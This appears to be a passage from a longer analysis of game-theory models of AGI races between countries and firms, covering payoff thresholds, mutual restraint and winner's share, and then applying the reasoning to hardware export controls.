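Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this idea to two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses these quantities:

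- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *S* is the follower's share of that value.
- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- *D* is the damage that each country suffers if it is not.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deployment.

The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both. It therefore cancels when a country compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever *V* exceeds:

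*V*ₚ = *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

A country that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would need a higher value:

*V*ₛ = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)*π*]

Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 80%, *D* is 500 and the follower gets nothing. Countries will then race once *V* passes 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 137.5. If *D* doubles, the threshold for racing stays at 12.5, while the threshold for a positive payoff rises to 262.5. Tan concludes that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter the race, and that a warning disaster would not either unless it led to new rules on liability or sharing the gains.

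This conclusion depends on the assumption that if one country holds back, the other deploys at once. The model compares leading with following on the same date but doesn't calculate the value of both countries waiting, which Tan leaves to future research.

Including it changes the result. If *V* is 100 in the example, the leader's payoff is −30 and the follower's is −100, but if neither deploys, both get 0 for now and can decide later. A country should go first if it is sure its rival will deploy, and wait if it is sure its rival will wait. If the country thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q*, waiting is worth −100*q*, compared with −30 for going first, so it should wait when *q* is below 30%.

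The size of the catastrophe, *D*, now affects the choice. Doubling *D* changes the payoffs to −130 for the leader and −200 for the follower, so waiting is better for any *q* up to 65%. A larger shared danger therefore makes restraint easier, as long as each country has some reason to expect restraint from the other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this expectation in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance a dangerous technology. Each can stop permanently and sees immediately if the other has stopped. The race then ends no later than the point at which the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit from moving ahead of a rival that does not advance. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

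In one of their examples, the extra profit from continuing is worth 0.8 per unit of time when the firms are level. The danger starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The race lasts at most ln(0.8/0.2) ÷ 0.4, or about 3.5 units of time. If the danger starts at 0.4 instead, the limit falls to about 1.7.

This restraint can break down if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if neither trusts the other to behave rationally. Both may then race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can occasionally do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

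In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can slow down, or pause and restart, rather than stop permanently, while safety research advances steadily. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves at 60% of the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety research then raises profits by 6% a year without the risk of disaster, so racing together is better for the firms only if the yearly risk of disaster is below about 4%. At somewhat higher risks, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, and at high risks only restraint can. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide new capabilities for longer.

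Tan's other important assumption is that the winner takes almost everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead varies the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser of a safe race may keep much of the benefit. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if the follower's share is large enough. With the numbers above, that means at least about 48%, which is nearly an equal split and would be hard to negotiate.

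The race argument applies only partly to hardware controls. In Tan's model, countries accept an expected loss because being second is even worse. The worked example already includes the loss from being late in its figure of 200 for waiting. Fear of a rival can therefore remove the extra value of waiting, but it cannot justify broadening controls when the probability is below the ordinary break-even level of 10.5%.

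A race could still develop between the regulator and foreign buyers. Buyers who expect wider controls will stockpile, and a regulator that expects stockpiling has more reason to broaden the controls early. At a 5% chance of a surprise, stockpiling would have to raise losses a great deal before broadening matched the other two options. The loss after a surprise would have to reach the 410 calculated earlier if the regulator waits, and rise from 80 to 370 if it prepares. Reliable shipment data would make this race less likely, because a regulator that could see buyers were not stockpiling would have less reason to act first.
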